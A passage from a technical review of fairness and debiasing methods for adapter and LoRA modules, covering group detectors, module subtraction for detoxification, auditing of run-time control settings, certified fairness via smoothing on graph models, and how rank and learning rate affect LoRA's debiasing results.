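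The improvement on photographs probably affects very few people. Blond people make up about 15% of the inputs. If accuracy had risen by 10 points for all of them, overall accuracy would have risen by about 1.5 points, but it rose by only 0.1. The "worst group" is therefore probably much smaller, such as blond men.

Zhou and colleagues also tried FairNet on hate speech, training a correction for race first and then one for gender. On BERT, the average difference between racial groups in true and false positive rates fell from 20.1 to 11.2 points with the first correction and to 9.8 with both. The gender difference fell from 12.9 to 8.2 points, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. On DistilBERT, a smaller model, the gender difference also fell, but the demographic parity gap grew from 7.4 to 12.9 points.

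### When the detector is wrong

If the detector misses someone, that person gets the original model's answer. If it raises a false alarm, a person outside the disadvantaged group gets a correction meant for someone else, which may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues work out when the overall accuracy doesn't fall:

TPR / FPR ≥ ((1 − p) / p) × (loss / gain)

TPR is the share of the disadvantaged group that the detector flags, FPR is the share of everyone else that it flags, and p is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. The gain is how much the correction would raise accuracy for the disadvantaged group if applied to all of its members, and the loss is how much it would lower accuracy for everyone else if applied to all of them. Suppose the group is 10% of the population, the gain is 10 points and the loss is 2 points. The right-hand side is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8,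 so the detector must flag members of the group at least 1.8 times as often as other people. On the photographs, it flagged them 27 times as often at a threshold of 0.5.

The formula assumes that the correction helps the people the detector finds as much as it would help those it misses. This may be false, because the people whose group is hardest to detect could also be the ones for whom the model works worst.

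The threshold gives the operator a control much like ω, except that it changes how many inputs get the correction instead of how strong the correction is:

| Threshold | Blond people flagged | Others flagged | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 94.1 | 87.1 |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 3.5% | 95.9 | 86.2 |
| 0.8 | 62.9% | 1.5% | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 95.8 | 77.9 |

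Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of a bad detector by training the detector on increasingly noisy group labels. When the labels were useless, it flagged 9% of blond people and 8% of everyone else. Worst-group accuracy returned to 77.8% and overall accuracy was 95.7%, both almost the same as with ordinary training. So in this test a failed detector removed the benefit but did little further harm. A detector that flagged nearly everyone would do more harm, judging by the first row of the table.

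FairNet's detector works only if a person's group can be predicted from the representation, and the methods in the previous section are designed to remove that information. FairNet also treats people differently according to their predicted group. Someone who timed the answers might be able to infer this prediction, because on BERT an input flagged for correction takes about 50% more computation than an unflagged one. Average computation rises by only 3.7% because few inputs are flagged.

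For image generators, *UnHype* (2026) replaces the on/off switch with a network that generates new LoRA weights for each prompt. For a safe prompt, these weights are close to zero, so the original model is almost unchanged.

### Adding and subtracting trained modules

An operator can also subtract a LoRA module to suppress the behaviour it was trained on. If training on toxic comments gives a module BA, the operator can use W₀ − λBA instead of W₀ + λBA, where W₀ is the frozen weights and λ sets the strength. This requires examples of the unwanted behaviour but not of the wanted behaviour.

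Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, point out that the operator must reverse the sign of only one of the two matrices, since (−B)(−A) equals BA. They reverse B. In the toy LoRA from the section on costs, the module turned both the man's vector (2, 1, 0, 4) and the woman's (1, 2, 0, 4) into (1.5, 1.5, 0, 4). With B reversed, it turns them into (2.5, 0.5, 0, 4) and (0.5, 2.5, 0, 4), which doubles the difference between them. Anyone with such a debiasing module can therefore try to use it to make a model more biased.

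Zhang and colleagues also add modules together. They trained one LoRA module on each of two language tasks and averaged the two, matrix by matrix. The combined module scored 78.7% and 86.3% on the tasks, compared with 81.2% and 86.8% for the specialised modules, without any further training. But averaging the matrices is not the same as averaging the modules' effects. With equal weights, the result is

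¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms belong to neither module. If A₁ and A₂ are nearly equal, the sum is still close to the true average of the two effects. This may be why merging worked slightly better when both modules had started from the same random A. An operator can avoid the extra terms by multiplying out each module's matrices before adding.

To test subtraction, Zhang and colleagues trained modules on toxic comments, subtracted them from GPT-2 large and generated 1,000 sentences with each resulting model. They chose λ separately for each method. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to see how much subtraction degraded the model's language.

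| Model | Toxic sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| Full fine-tuning subtracted, λ = 0.5 | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| LoRA subtracted, λ = 1 | 0.1% | 16.67 |

LoRA removed more toxicity than full fine-tuning and did less damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing fewer weights is less likely to disturb unrelated abilities.

They then applied the method to Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Llama with a LoRA module for following instructions. They continued training that module on toxic answers, then subtracted 0.4 times the change. On 100 toxic instructions, the share of toxic answers fell from 20% to 6%. On 100 normal instructions, human judges preferred the new model's answer 27% of the time and the original's 31%, and rated the rest as ties.

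### What else subtraction removes

Besides toxicity, a module trained on toxic text learns to write comments and perhaps to answer in a certain format, so subtracting the module also takes away some of those abilities. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem on Llama-2-7B. Plain subtraction lowered toxicity on the ToxiGen benchmark only from 79.1% to 73.1%, while the average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 35.9 to 31.5.

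Damirchi and colleagues' remedy is to subtract only the parts of the toxic module that other modules don't share. They compared it with the changes from other fine-tuned versions of the same model, including ones trained on physics problems and Roman history. In each layer, they looked for directions in the toxic module that were within about 23 degrees of a direction in another module, and removed them before subtracting the rest. Toxicity then fell to 32.1%, and the average on the other tests was 34.2. The other scores dropped, however, when they subtracted the remainder too strongly.

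Subtracting a module fails most clearly when it holds both wanted and unwanted material. *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a single LoRA module was trained to add two sets of facts to Llama 3.2-3B, and one set then had to be removed. Subtracting the whole module removed 99.8% of the unwanted facts, but the model could then answer only 0.4% of the questions about the set meant to be kept.

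They therefore scored each of the module's rank dimensions (a column of B and the matching row of A) by how strongly it responded to the unwanted facts, and subtracted only the top-scoring half. Together with further training to forget the unwanted facts and restore the others, this removed 77.4% of the unwanted facts and kept 71.6% of the rest. In a smaller test, the procedure without selective subtraction removed 43% and kept 90%, while the full procedure removed 71% and kept 76%. Selecting dimensions avoided the collapse, but the model still lost a considerable share of the facts it was meant to keep.

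Another approach is to protect the wanted abilities while training the harmful model. One method compared in *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trains a model on 40,000 harmful examples while also training it to retain a chosen subject area, then subtracts the full resulting change from the original model.

### Who sets the control

These methods differ in who controls the adapter's effect. Masoudian and colleagues imagine giving users of a search engine a "control knob" for neutrality. They also warn against misuse where fairness matters most, as in job recommendations, because the same model can give biased or debiased answers depending on ω. An employer who could lower ω unnoticed could show an auditor the debiased model and use the biased one. With FairNet, the operator chooses the threshold, and the detector's output then determines whether the adapter is applied to each input. A developer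 who merges a subtracted module into the weights makes the choice in advance.

The setting is also harder to check in some systems, such as ConGater, which uses the same weights at every value of ω. An auditor can't tell from a copy of the weights which value was used, so the operator would have to record it with each answer. If the operator also saved the input and the exact output probabilities, an auditor could rerun the input at the recorded setting and check whether the probabilities match.

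A useful record for FairNet would contain the threshold, the detector's score and whether the LoRA module was active. But these scores are also guesses about people's race or gender, so the operator would have to protect them.

The strength λ with which a module was merged can be calculated from the merged weights, but only with both the original matrix and the module. Suppose an entry is 0.80 in the original matrix, 0.10 in the module and 0.76 in the merged matrix. The developer must have subtracted the module with λ = 0.4, since 0.80 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.76. Every other entry should give the same λ.

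It is sometimes possible to find out what a module was trained on from the module alone. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) shows this for modules trained to generate images of child sexual abuse. Its method identifies the subject from the main direction in which a module changes the model's vectors, without generating any images. Rescaling a module doesn't change this direction, so the method still works, but the direction can't reveal the module's strength. The direction alone also can't show whether a module is meant for adding or subtracting, because it is the same for BA and −BA.

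## Certifying that predictions do not depend on the attribute

The results so far all come from tests, and a better probe or new data could overturn them. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a prediction stays the same under every change of a specified kind. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness*, certify individual predictions with an adapter method called GraphPAR. Their certificates cover only movement along a single direction in the model's vectors, which is narrower than a change of race or gender.

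### Pre-trained graph models

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, such as users and their friendships in a social network. A graph neural network starts with a vector of each node's features and repeatedly updates it with information from the node's neighbours. During pre-training, the network learns general patterns without task labels. EdgePred, one of the pre-trained models in the experiments, learned to predict which nodes are linked. Another, DGI, learned node vectors that carry information about the graph as a whole. A developer can then freeze the network and use its vectors for a task such as predicting which bank customers will default.

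These vectors can encode a protected attribute even if the developer deletes it from the features. *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (Yang, Fu and Li, 2025) reports that most users in two samples from the social network Pokec have links mainly to their own group, so a user's neighbours indicate the user's group. Other features can also indicate a protected attribute. In a German credit data set, for example, housing status and length of residence differ between men and women.

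### Training along one direction

GraphPAR needs to know the protected attribute for some of the nodes. It averages the frozen model's vectors for each group and takes the difference:

α = (average h of one group) − (average h of the other)

In the toy example from the opening section, the man's vector was (2, 1, 0, 4) and the woman's was (1, 2, 0, 4). If these are the group averages, α is (1, −1, 0, 0). Adding α to the woman's vector gives the man's.

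The method then considers every vector h + tα with t between −ε and ε. The standard setting is ε = 0.5, so the woman's range runs from (0.5, 2.5, 0, 4) to (1.5, 1.5, 0, 4).

The adapter g takes the frozen model's final vector, shrinks it to half its length and expands it again. The adapter has 91% fewer weights than the backbone. A classifier d turns the adapter's output into a prediction. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of training g and d, where y is the correct label and ℓ is the usual penalty −ln(p).

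**Random sampling** draws 20 values of t for each node and trains on all the shifted vectors:

loss = average of ℓ(d(g(h + tα)), y)

**Worst-case training** penalises the largest distance that the adapter's output moves within the range:

loss = λ max ‖g(h) − g(h + tα)‖ + ℓ(d(g(h)), y)

The factor λ, normally 0.1, sets the weight of this penalty. In practice the method takes the maximum over a random sample of points, again 20 by default. The toy adapter would have a penalty of zero, because it maps every vector in the woman's range to (1.5, 1.5, 0, 4). Random sampling only rewards correct answers, so the adapter's output may still change a lot as long as the classifier answers correctly.

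### How the certificate works

Checking 20 points can't rule out that some other point in the range would change the prediction. The certificate covers all of them by smoothing, which means adding random noise many times and combining the results. It has three steps:

1. Smoothing the adapter gives a distance d_cs. The adapter's output moves no further than this anywhere in the range.
2. Smoothing the classifier gives a distance d_rs. Its answer stays the same if its input moves by less than this.
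3. If d_cs is less than d_rs, no point in the range can change the prediction, so the method certifies the node.

The classifier step comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of a vector and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower limit on the probability of the most common label and p_B an upper limit on that of any other, then

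d_rs = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. With σ = 1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so d_rs = ½ × 2.56 = 1.28. Moving the vector by 1.28 could, at worst, lower the winning label's share from 90% to 50%, and any smaller move leaves it in the majority. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, d_rs is only 0.25.

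The adapter step comes from *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021). An adapter outputs a vector, so there are no labels to count, and the smoothed adapter returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input. Suppose a ball of radius R around this centre would still contain more than half of the noisy outputs if the input moved anywhere within the range. The smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs for the moved input then has radius at most R and must overlap the ball of radius R, so the two centres are at most 2R apart.

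If the noise added to t has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the maximum shift, then R is the radius of the smallest ball that contains 84% of the noisy outputs at the original point, ignoring small corrections for sampling. The share must be 84% because a shift of one standard deviation can lower it to 50% at worst. The smallest ball is hard to find exactly, so Kumar and Goldstein use the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others as the centre, which raises the bound from 2R to 3R.

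If R is 0.3, d_cs is 0.9. This is less than 1.28, so the method certifies the prediction. If R is 0.5, d_cs is 1.5, so the method doesn't certify it. The prediction might still be the same throughout the range, since both distances are worst-case bounds. A low share of certified nodes therefore doesn't mean that the other predictions change.

Both steps rely on random samples, so each has a small chance of error. If that chance is 1% per step, each node's certificate holds with at least 98% confidence. For 30,000 bank customers, this guarantee is consistent with up to 600 wrong certificates.

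The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model. An operator who wants the guarantee must use that model for real decisions and run the adapter and classifier on many noisy copies of the backbone's output each time. The backbone needs to run only once per decision, because the noise is added to its output.

### Results on four graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested GraphPAR on four data sets. Credit contains 30,000 bank customers, and the task is to predict default without regard to age. In Pokec_z and Pokec_n, the two samples of Pokec users, the task is to predict field of work, and the protected attribute is region. In Income, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the protected attribute is race.

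These are the results with DGI as the frozen backbone. The gap is the demographic parity gap in percentage points.

| Data set | Gap: no debiasing | Random sampling | Worst case | Certified: no debiasing | Random sampling | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 7.87 | 5.93 | 3.81 | 27.63% | 37.05% | 89.59% |
| Pokec_z | 4.69 | 1.90 | 1.64 | 1.47% | 10.99% | 94.51% |
| Pokec_n | 3.58 | 1.19 | 1.73 | 0.70% | 0.52% | 77.97% |
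| Income | 23.07 | 15.43 | 8.75 | 0.02% | 0.94% | 81.01% |

On Credit, worst-case training halved the gap and certified nearly 90% of the nodes. Accuracy fell from 75.72% to 74.37%, but it varied by more than two points between runs, so the drop may be due to chance. The smoothed models had almost equal accuracy, 72.80% without debiasing and 72.71% with it. Smoothing itself therefore seems to lower accuracy by two or three points.

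Random sampling certified far fewer nodes. On Pokec_n it certified slightly fewer than no debiasing, and with a third backbone, GCA, the share of certified nodes fell from 17.80% to 10.03%. A plausible reason is that its loss does not directly penalise movement in the adapter's output. Yet on Pokec_n with DGI, random sampling had the smallest gap between groups, so a developer who chose the method with the most certificates would have ended up with a larger gap.

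Worst-case training certified between 77.97% and 96.28% of nodes across the three backbones. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) had already applied the same kind of direction, worst-case loss and certificate to photographs, using a pre-trained image generator. On the task of recognising a smile regardless of how pale the person's skin was, the paper certified 0.6% of photographs with ordinary training, 12.2% with randomly shifted training examples and 98.0% with worst-case training. Accuracy barely changed. Each photograph took up to six seconds to evaluate, so the evaluation used only 312.

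The experiments provide little evidence on whether freezing GraphPAR's backbone helps or hurts. FairGNN, which trains a whole graph network against an adversary, had gaps of 1.91 on Pokec_z and 1.41 on Pokec_n, close to GraphPAR's. GraphPAR's gaps were smaller on Credit and Income, where FairGNN's were 9.20 and 15.39. But FairGNN did not start from DGI. Isolating the effect of freezing would require fine-tuning all of DGI with the worst-case loss, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

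### One estimated direction

Zhang and colleagues describe the guarantee as covering a gradual change from male to female, but at ε = 0.5 it covers only half of that change. The woman's certificate reaches (1.5, 1.5, 0, 4) but not the man's vector, (2, 1, 0, 4). If the man also has a certificate, the two ranges meet at that halfway point, so both people must get the same prediction. Her certificate alone doesn't guarantee this. Setting ε to 1 would cover the full difference between the averages. Zhang and colleagues warn that values above 1 would probably reduce accuracy.

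Even the full difference is only an average, and a real person may differ from a counterpart in the other group in some other way. In the example of nurses and surgeons from the section on hiding attributes, the averages for women and men are equal, so α is zero and the range shrinks to a single point. Every person the smoothed classifier can label with a clear majority would get a certificate, even though gender is still readable within each occupation.

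The direction also combines everything that differs between the groups on average. If older customers have longer credit histories, moving along α changes age and credit history together, in a fixed proportion, so the certificate doesn't cover a change in age alone.

Part of α may even point towards the task label. If 70% of younger customers default and 20% of older ones do, α includes half of the average difference between defaulters and everyone else. Training the adapter to ignore α then makes it ignore some of what predicts default. LEACE also relies on the difference between group averages, and He and colleagues show that this overlap can reduce its accuracy. They propose removing only the average differences within each task label. On chest X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE, with about as much leakage within each diagnosis. GraphPAR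 could calculate α within each label too, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether α represents the protected attribute. They trained a classifier to predict the attribute, then moved all the test vectors along α. The classifier's accuracy fell towards 50%, and moving the vectors in other directions had less effect. This shows that the classifier relied on α, but not that α holds all the information about the attribute. Moving every vector by the same amount removes no information, so a new classifier trained on the moved vectors would do as well as the old one did on the original vectors.

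The guarantee also applies only from the frozen model's output onward. Changing a customer's recorded age or a user's friends could move that output vector in directions other than α, which the certificate doesn't cover. GraphPAR's proof adds noise only along α and establishes the guarantee only along that line, although the paper's main description of smoothing adds noise in every direction.

### Certified individuals, unequal groups

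A model can have a certificate for every person and still treat two groups very differently. Suppose each vector has two entries. The first is 0 for women and 1 for men. The second is 5 for every woman, 2 for half of the men and 8 for the other half. The second entry averages 5 in both groups, so α is (1, 0). A bank that approves loans when the second entry is above 6 would approve half of the men and none of the women.

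Moving along α changes only the first entry, so it never changes a decision. With noise of 1, everyone is far enough from the threshold to get a certificate. But the bank approves half of the men and none of the women, a demographic parity gap of 50 points. A non-linear probe can also identify everyone's gender from the second entry alone, by checking whether it equals 5. Equal averages prevent only linear probes from identifying gender, as *LEACE* (2023) proves, and they don't guarantee equal approval rates.

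The experiments on Income support the same conclusion. With EdgePred as the backbone, worst-case training certified 80.62% of nodes but left a gap of 11.68 points. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the certified shares come from the smoothed model and the gaps apparently come from the ordinary one.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, offer a guarantee for groups instead. Their method, FRG, aims to limit the demographic parity gap of every classifier that anyone might train on a set of vectors. The largest possible gap comes from the classifier that best separates the groups, so they look for that one:

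1. They divide the data into two parts and train a representation on one.
2. On the same part, they train an adversary to predict the protected attribute from the vectors.
3. They run the adversary on the other part and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between groups in how often it gives a particular answer.
4. If the whole interval is within a chosen limit, they accept the representation. Otherwise the method reports that it found no solution.

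Suppose the adversary predicts "woman" for 55% of 2,000 women and 48% of 2,000 men. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.9 to 10.1. The representation would pass with a limit of 15 points and narrowly fail with a limit of 10.

The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but Luo and colleagues train an adversary and treat it as close to the best. The section on hiding attributes gave several cases in which a new classifier found information that an adversary had missed. However, FRG consistently kept the gap within the limit in Luo and colleagues' experiments on three data sets. The experiments did not use adapters, but the last three steps need only vectors and group labels, so a developer could apply them to an adapter's output.

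*FARE* (2022) restricts the encoder that produces the vectors so it can calculate an upper bound on the unfairness of any classifier without having to find the best adversary. The restriction loses some information, and *FARE*'s best accuracy was up to 1.5 points below that of a model without fairness constraints. The bound was tighter on a larger data set.

### Certificates for newer models

For graph models, Yang and colleagues' method, ADPrompt, trains small prompts on a frozen backbone. One part multiplies each node's features by numbers between 0 and 1, and another adjusts the information passed between neighbouring nodes. With a GraphCL backbone, ADPrompt reduced the demographic parity gap on Pokec_n from 3.84 to 0.58 points and raised accuracy from 70.42% to 76.05%. On German credit data, the gap stayed at about 2.6 points.

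They also present a theoretical bound on the difference between the groups' average outputs, but don't use it to certify any node. One step of the proof is doubtful. They infer that because scaling the features can't add information about the attribute, it can't increase the difference between group averages. In the bank example, halving every 8 and leaving the other numbers alone adds no information about gender, but it lowers the men's average from 5 to 3 while the women's stays at 5.

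Other recent methods guarantee fairness by changing or training the whole network. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) calculate the lowest and highest values that each part of a network can reach when a person's protected attributes vary. They retrain the earlier layers to narrow these ranges, then use a mathematical solver to change the last layer so that the decision stays the same across them. The guarantee requires no random sampling and covers changes to the input itself. The guarantee applies only to the people selected for the repair, but across the full data sets the method removed 95.93% of the unfairness on average, compared with 71.44% for the best alternative.

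*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from a provably fair network and preserves this property during training. Neither method keeps a frozen backbone, so an operator could not restore the original model by detaching a module.

Adapter methods for language models address some of GraphPAR's gaps but do not certify fairness. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) targets non-linear encoding by adding many cosine functions of a frozen model's vector to that vector. INLP, the projection method from the section on hiding attributes, can then remove curved patterns as well as linear ones. LoRA modules restore some of the lost accuracy. The evidence that this hides the attribute is again that a probe, here one with two layers, fails to recover it.

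*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives guarantees for adapted language models of up to 8 billion weights that judge whether content is safe. The guarantees limit the models' error rate on new examples. Simpler adapters allow tighter limits, which favours small modules. But a limit on the overall error rate does not show which groups the errors affect.

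Smoothing larger models is also difficult because the model must stay accurate when its input is noisy. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that medical models for images and text do not stay accurate on noisy input without special training, and adapts frozen models to cope with noise. GraphPAR needed a similar step, so after training the adapter, Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on noisy vectors for another 100 rounds.

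## How much rank a change of behaviour needs

A small module takes little compute to train and little space to store, but it may be too small to make the change a developer wants. Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, report that LoRA at low ranks leaves much of a model's toxic language in place, while full fine-tuning removes most of it. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, find no consistent harm to fairness from LoRA and little effect of rank. The two studies address somewhat different questions, which explains part of the conflict, and learning rates may explain much of the rest.

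### What the rank limits

LoRA's matrix A reduces the input to r numbers. LoRA multiplies each column of B by one of these numbers and adds the sum to the output, so across all inputs it can change the output in at most r independent directions.

In the section on costs, a rank-1 module evened out the first two entries of (2, 1, 0, 4), where the toy backbone encoded gender. Suppose the backbone also encodes age in the difference between the last two entries. Evening out both pairs gives (1.5, 1.5, 2, 2). A rank-1 module cannot do this for everybody, because gender and age vary separately and its correction for each person depends on a single number. A rank-2 module has one number for each attribute, which is enough.

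This limit applies to each matrix separately. A model has dozens or hundreds of matrices with non-linear functions between them, so rank-1 changes to all of them still allow far more than one kind of change overall. One direction can also have a large effect if a behaviour, such as refusing a request, already depends on it.

Full fine-tuning has no limit on rank and spreads its changes over many directions. The stable rank measures this spread by comparing a matrix's total energy with the energy in its largest direction, as *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* describes. If a change has strengths of 3, 1 and 1 in three directions, its stable rank is (9 + 1 + 1)/9, or about 1.2. With three equal strengths it would be 3. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model to refuse harmful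 requests and found stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers. They got the same behaviour from LoRA at rank 1, so full fine-tuning can use a far higher rank than a task needs.

### Toxic completions at ranks 2 to 64

Das and colleagues worked with Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B, two open models from Meta, and prompts about gender and sexual orientation, such as "She should work as a". The experiment had four steps:

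1. The original model completed the prompts.
2. Another language model, Tulu, picked out the toxic completions and wrote five harmless replacements for each.
3. Das and colleagues trained the original model on the replacements, either by full fine-tuning or with LoRA at ranks 2, 4, 8, 32 and 64.
4. Tulu judged the new models' completions.

Most of the toxic completions remained at low ranks, whereas full fine-tuning removed most of them. On one prompt, OPT with a rank-2 module predicted the same words as the original model with almost the same confidence, and its predictions moved towards those of the fully fine-tuned model as the rank rose. Across many prompts, full fine-tuning of Llama-2 changed the next-word probabilities much more than LoRA did at any rank.

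Das and colleagues conclude that low-rank training can miss critical information in the training data. But the results would look much the same if the LoRA models had enough capacity and had learned less by the time training stopped. The paper also reports no measure of general language quality, so it is unclear whether all of the larger change from full fine-tuning was useful. And Tulu generated the training text and scored the results, which could favour whichever model had moved closest to Tulu's style.

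In the subtraction experiment in the section on run-time control, however, LoRA removed more of GPT-2 large's toxicity than full fine-tuning did. A low-rank change can therefore capture much of what makes a model's text toxic, at least in GPT-2.

Das and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell positive from negative text, using film reviews (IMDb) and short sentences (SST2). They removed part of one group from the training data and measured the difference in accuracy between the groups. These are the gaps in percentage points for one of the two group sizes they tabulate:

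| Training | GPT-2, IMDb | GPT-2, SST2 | OPT 1.3B, SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 7.8 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

GPT-2's gap narrows steadily as the rank rises, but OPT's barely changes. With the other group sizes, the gap on IMDb was slightly smaller at rank 64 (10.3) than with full fine-tuning (11.2).

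The "groups" in this test are the positive and the negative texts, not groups of people, so the gap shows how much worse the classifier does on the label it saw less often. A classifier that has learned little tends to favour the common label, so wide gaps at low rank would be expected from too little training. We can infer little from them about how well the classifier does for women and men or for different races.

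### Adapters trained for ordinary tasks

Ding and colleagues compared results across groups of people to find out whether LoRA makes a model less fair as a side effect, so they chose tasks that do not teach fairness. They trained Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech, translate and predict text, and they trained two image models to guess the age or gender of people in photographs.

On hate speech about religion, LoRA's accuracy on the worst-performing group was generally similar to that of full fine-tuning, and which method looked fairer could differ between Llama and Mistral. In age classification, LoRA looked less fair on the smaller image model, ViT-Base, with lower accuracy for Black people, but the difference disappeared with the stronger Swin-v2-Large. An apparent disadvantage could also depend on the fairness measure. In gender classification on ViT-Base, LoRA looked worse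 on error rates but about equal on how often the model answered "female".

This comparison is more reliable than the one by Das and colleagues for two reasons. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds, and they raised the rank where necessary until LoRA matched full fine-tuning in overall performance. Matching performance rules out the simplest explanation for a gap, that the LoRA models were trained too little. But their results do not show whether LoRA can remove a behaviour the model already has, which the toxicity experiment tested.

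Bui and von der Wense (2024), in *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules*, tested bottleneck adapters as well as LoRA, again with no debiasing aim. They used BERT, GPT-2 and two sizes of RoBERTa to detect toxic text and to classify occupations, tuned the learning rate for each method and ran five seeds. The modules usually cost less than one point of accuracy, and their effects on fairness went both ways:

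- On one collection of toxic posts, LoRA widened RoBERTa-large's gap in error rates for posts about religion from 16.7 to 21.5 points.
- On the same collection, LoRA narrowed RoBERTa-base's gap for posts about race from 19.2 to 14.4.
- In occupations with mostly women, LoRA widened RoBERTa-base's gender gap from 20.8 to 24.0 points.

The modules rarely added bias when the fully fine-tuned model had little, but they could increase or reduce it considerably when that model had a lot. Bui and von der Wense therefore recommend checking each case. They also tried LoRA at ranks 8, 16 and 64 and found no clear pattern in fairness, which agrees with Ding and colleagues. Similarly, much wider adapters brought no reliable improvement in the experiments with swapped text for race and religion.

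### Learning rate, batch size and early steps

Das and colleagues give one learning rate for each task, 5 × 10⁻⁵ for toxicity and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for classification, and no separate rate for LoRA. If they used the same rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, LoRA was at a disadvantage, since it works best at about ten times the full fine-tuning rate. Thinking Machines Lab confirmed this ratio on 14 Llama and Qwen models. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, preliminary evidence suggested about 15 times.

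Short runs need a higher learning rate because B starts at zero. Changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, a delay that full fine-tuning doesn't have.

The toxicity training runs may well have been short, because Das and colleagues went through the data only once, with 256 examples per step. If the original model had produced 1,000 toxic completions, training on the 5,000 replacements would have taken about 20 steps.

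Large batches can also hurt LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab found that when training on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and raising the rank did not help. This is probably because a product of two matrices trains less well with large batches than a single matrix does.

Lee and Lee show how settings like these can lead papers to contradictory conclusions. They compared two variants of LoRA: PiSSA, which starts training from the strongest directions of the original weight matrix, and MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest. Each had reportedly beaten plain LoRA on the same benchmarks. When Lee and Lee tested both on mathematics with Llama-2-7B, PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, just as in the original experiments. Plain LoRA beat both when it used its own best batch size.

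They also found that when the number of steps was fixed at 200, larger batches did better up to a point, so part of the harm from large batches in a single pass comes from taking fewer steps. The best learning rate was often around 3 × 10⁻⁴, six times the 5 × 10⁻⁵ used in the toxicity experiment on the same model. This makes the toxicity rate look low, but it does not establish the best rate for removing toxicity, because mathematics is a different task.

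None of this explains by itself why toxicity fell as the rank rose, but step size could. LoRA usually divides the update by the rank, which makes early training almost identical at every rank. But Das and colleagues write the update as W₀ plus the product of the two matrices, without that division. If they trained it that way, a higher rank also meant larger steps. Each of the r columns contributes about the same expected change in the first step, so rank 64 would move the model about 32 times as far as rank 2.

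*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* also reports that the best learning rate changes with the adapter's rank. When the adapter's output is divided by its rank, Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate changed less than twofold between ranks 4 and 512. Comparing ranks at a single learning rate is reasonably safe with that division but risky without it.

A rough count suggests that even rank 2 could store the data. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising a typical text data set takes at most about one bit per token, and cites evidence that a network can store about two bits per weight. If the 5,000 replacements had 20 tokens each, they would contain at most about 100,000 bits. A rank-2 LoRA on only the query and value matrices of Llama-2 7B has about a million weights, enough to store about two million bits. The count doesn't show whether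 two directions per matrix are the right ones for the change. Still, the learning rate is the first thing to check, and nobody appears to have repeated the toxicity experiment with a rate tuned for LoRA.

### A calibration on two measured biases

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) provides a more careful comparison on a related problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the answer human raters preferred. If the raters favour something irrelevant, such as a woman's name at the end of the answer, the model learns to favour it too.

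BA-DPO adds a trainable number θ for this preference. Suppose raters choose the answer with the woman's name in 66% of otherwise identical pairs. Setting θ to about 0.68 accounts for this, because 1/(1 + e^−0.68) ≈ 0.66. The model then no longer has to change to fit the ratings.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this with simulated raters who favoured women's names and names associated with Black Americans. The starting model gave women's names a probability of 49.8%. Before training larger models with LoRA, they calibrated it on a model with 0.5 billion weights. "Shift avoided" is the share of DPO's added bias that BA-DPO prevented.

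| Training | Learning rate | Women's names, DPO | Women's names, BA-DPO | Shift avoided, gender | Shift avoided, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
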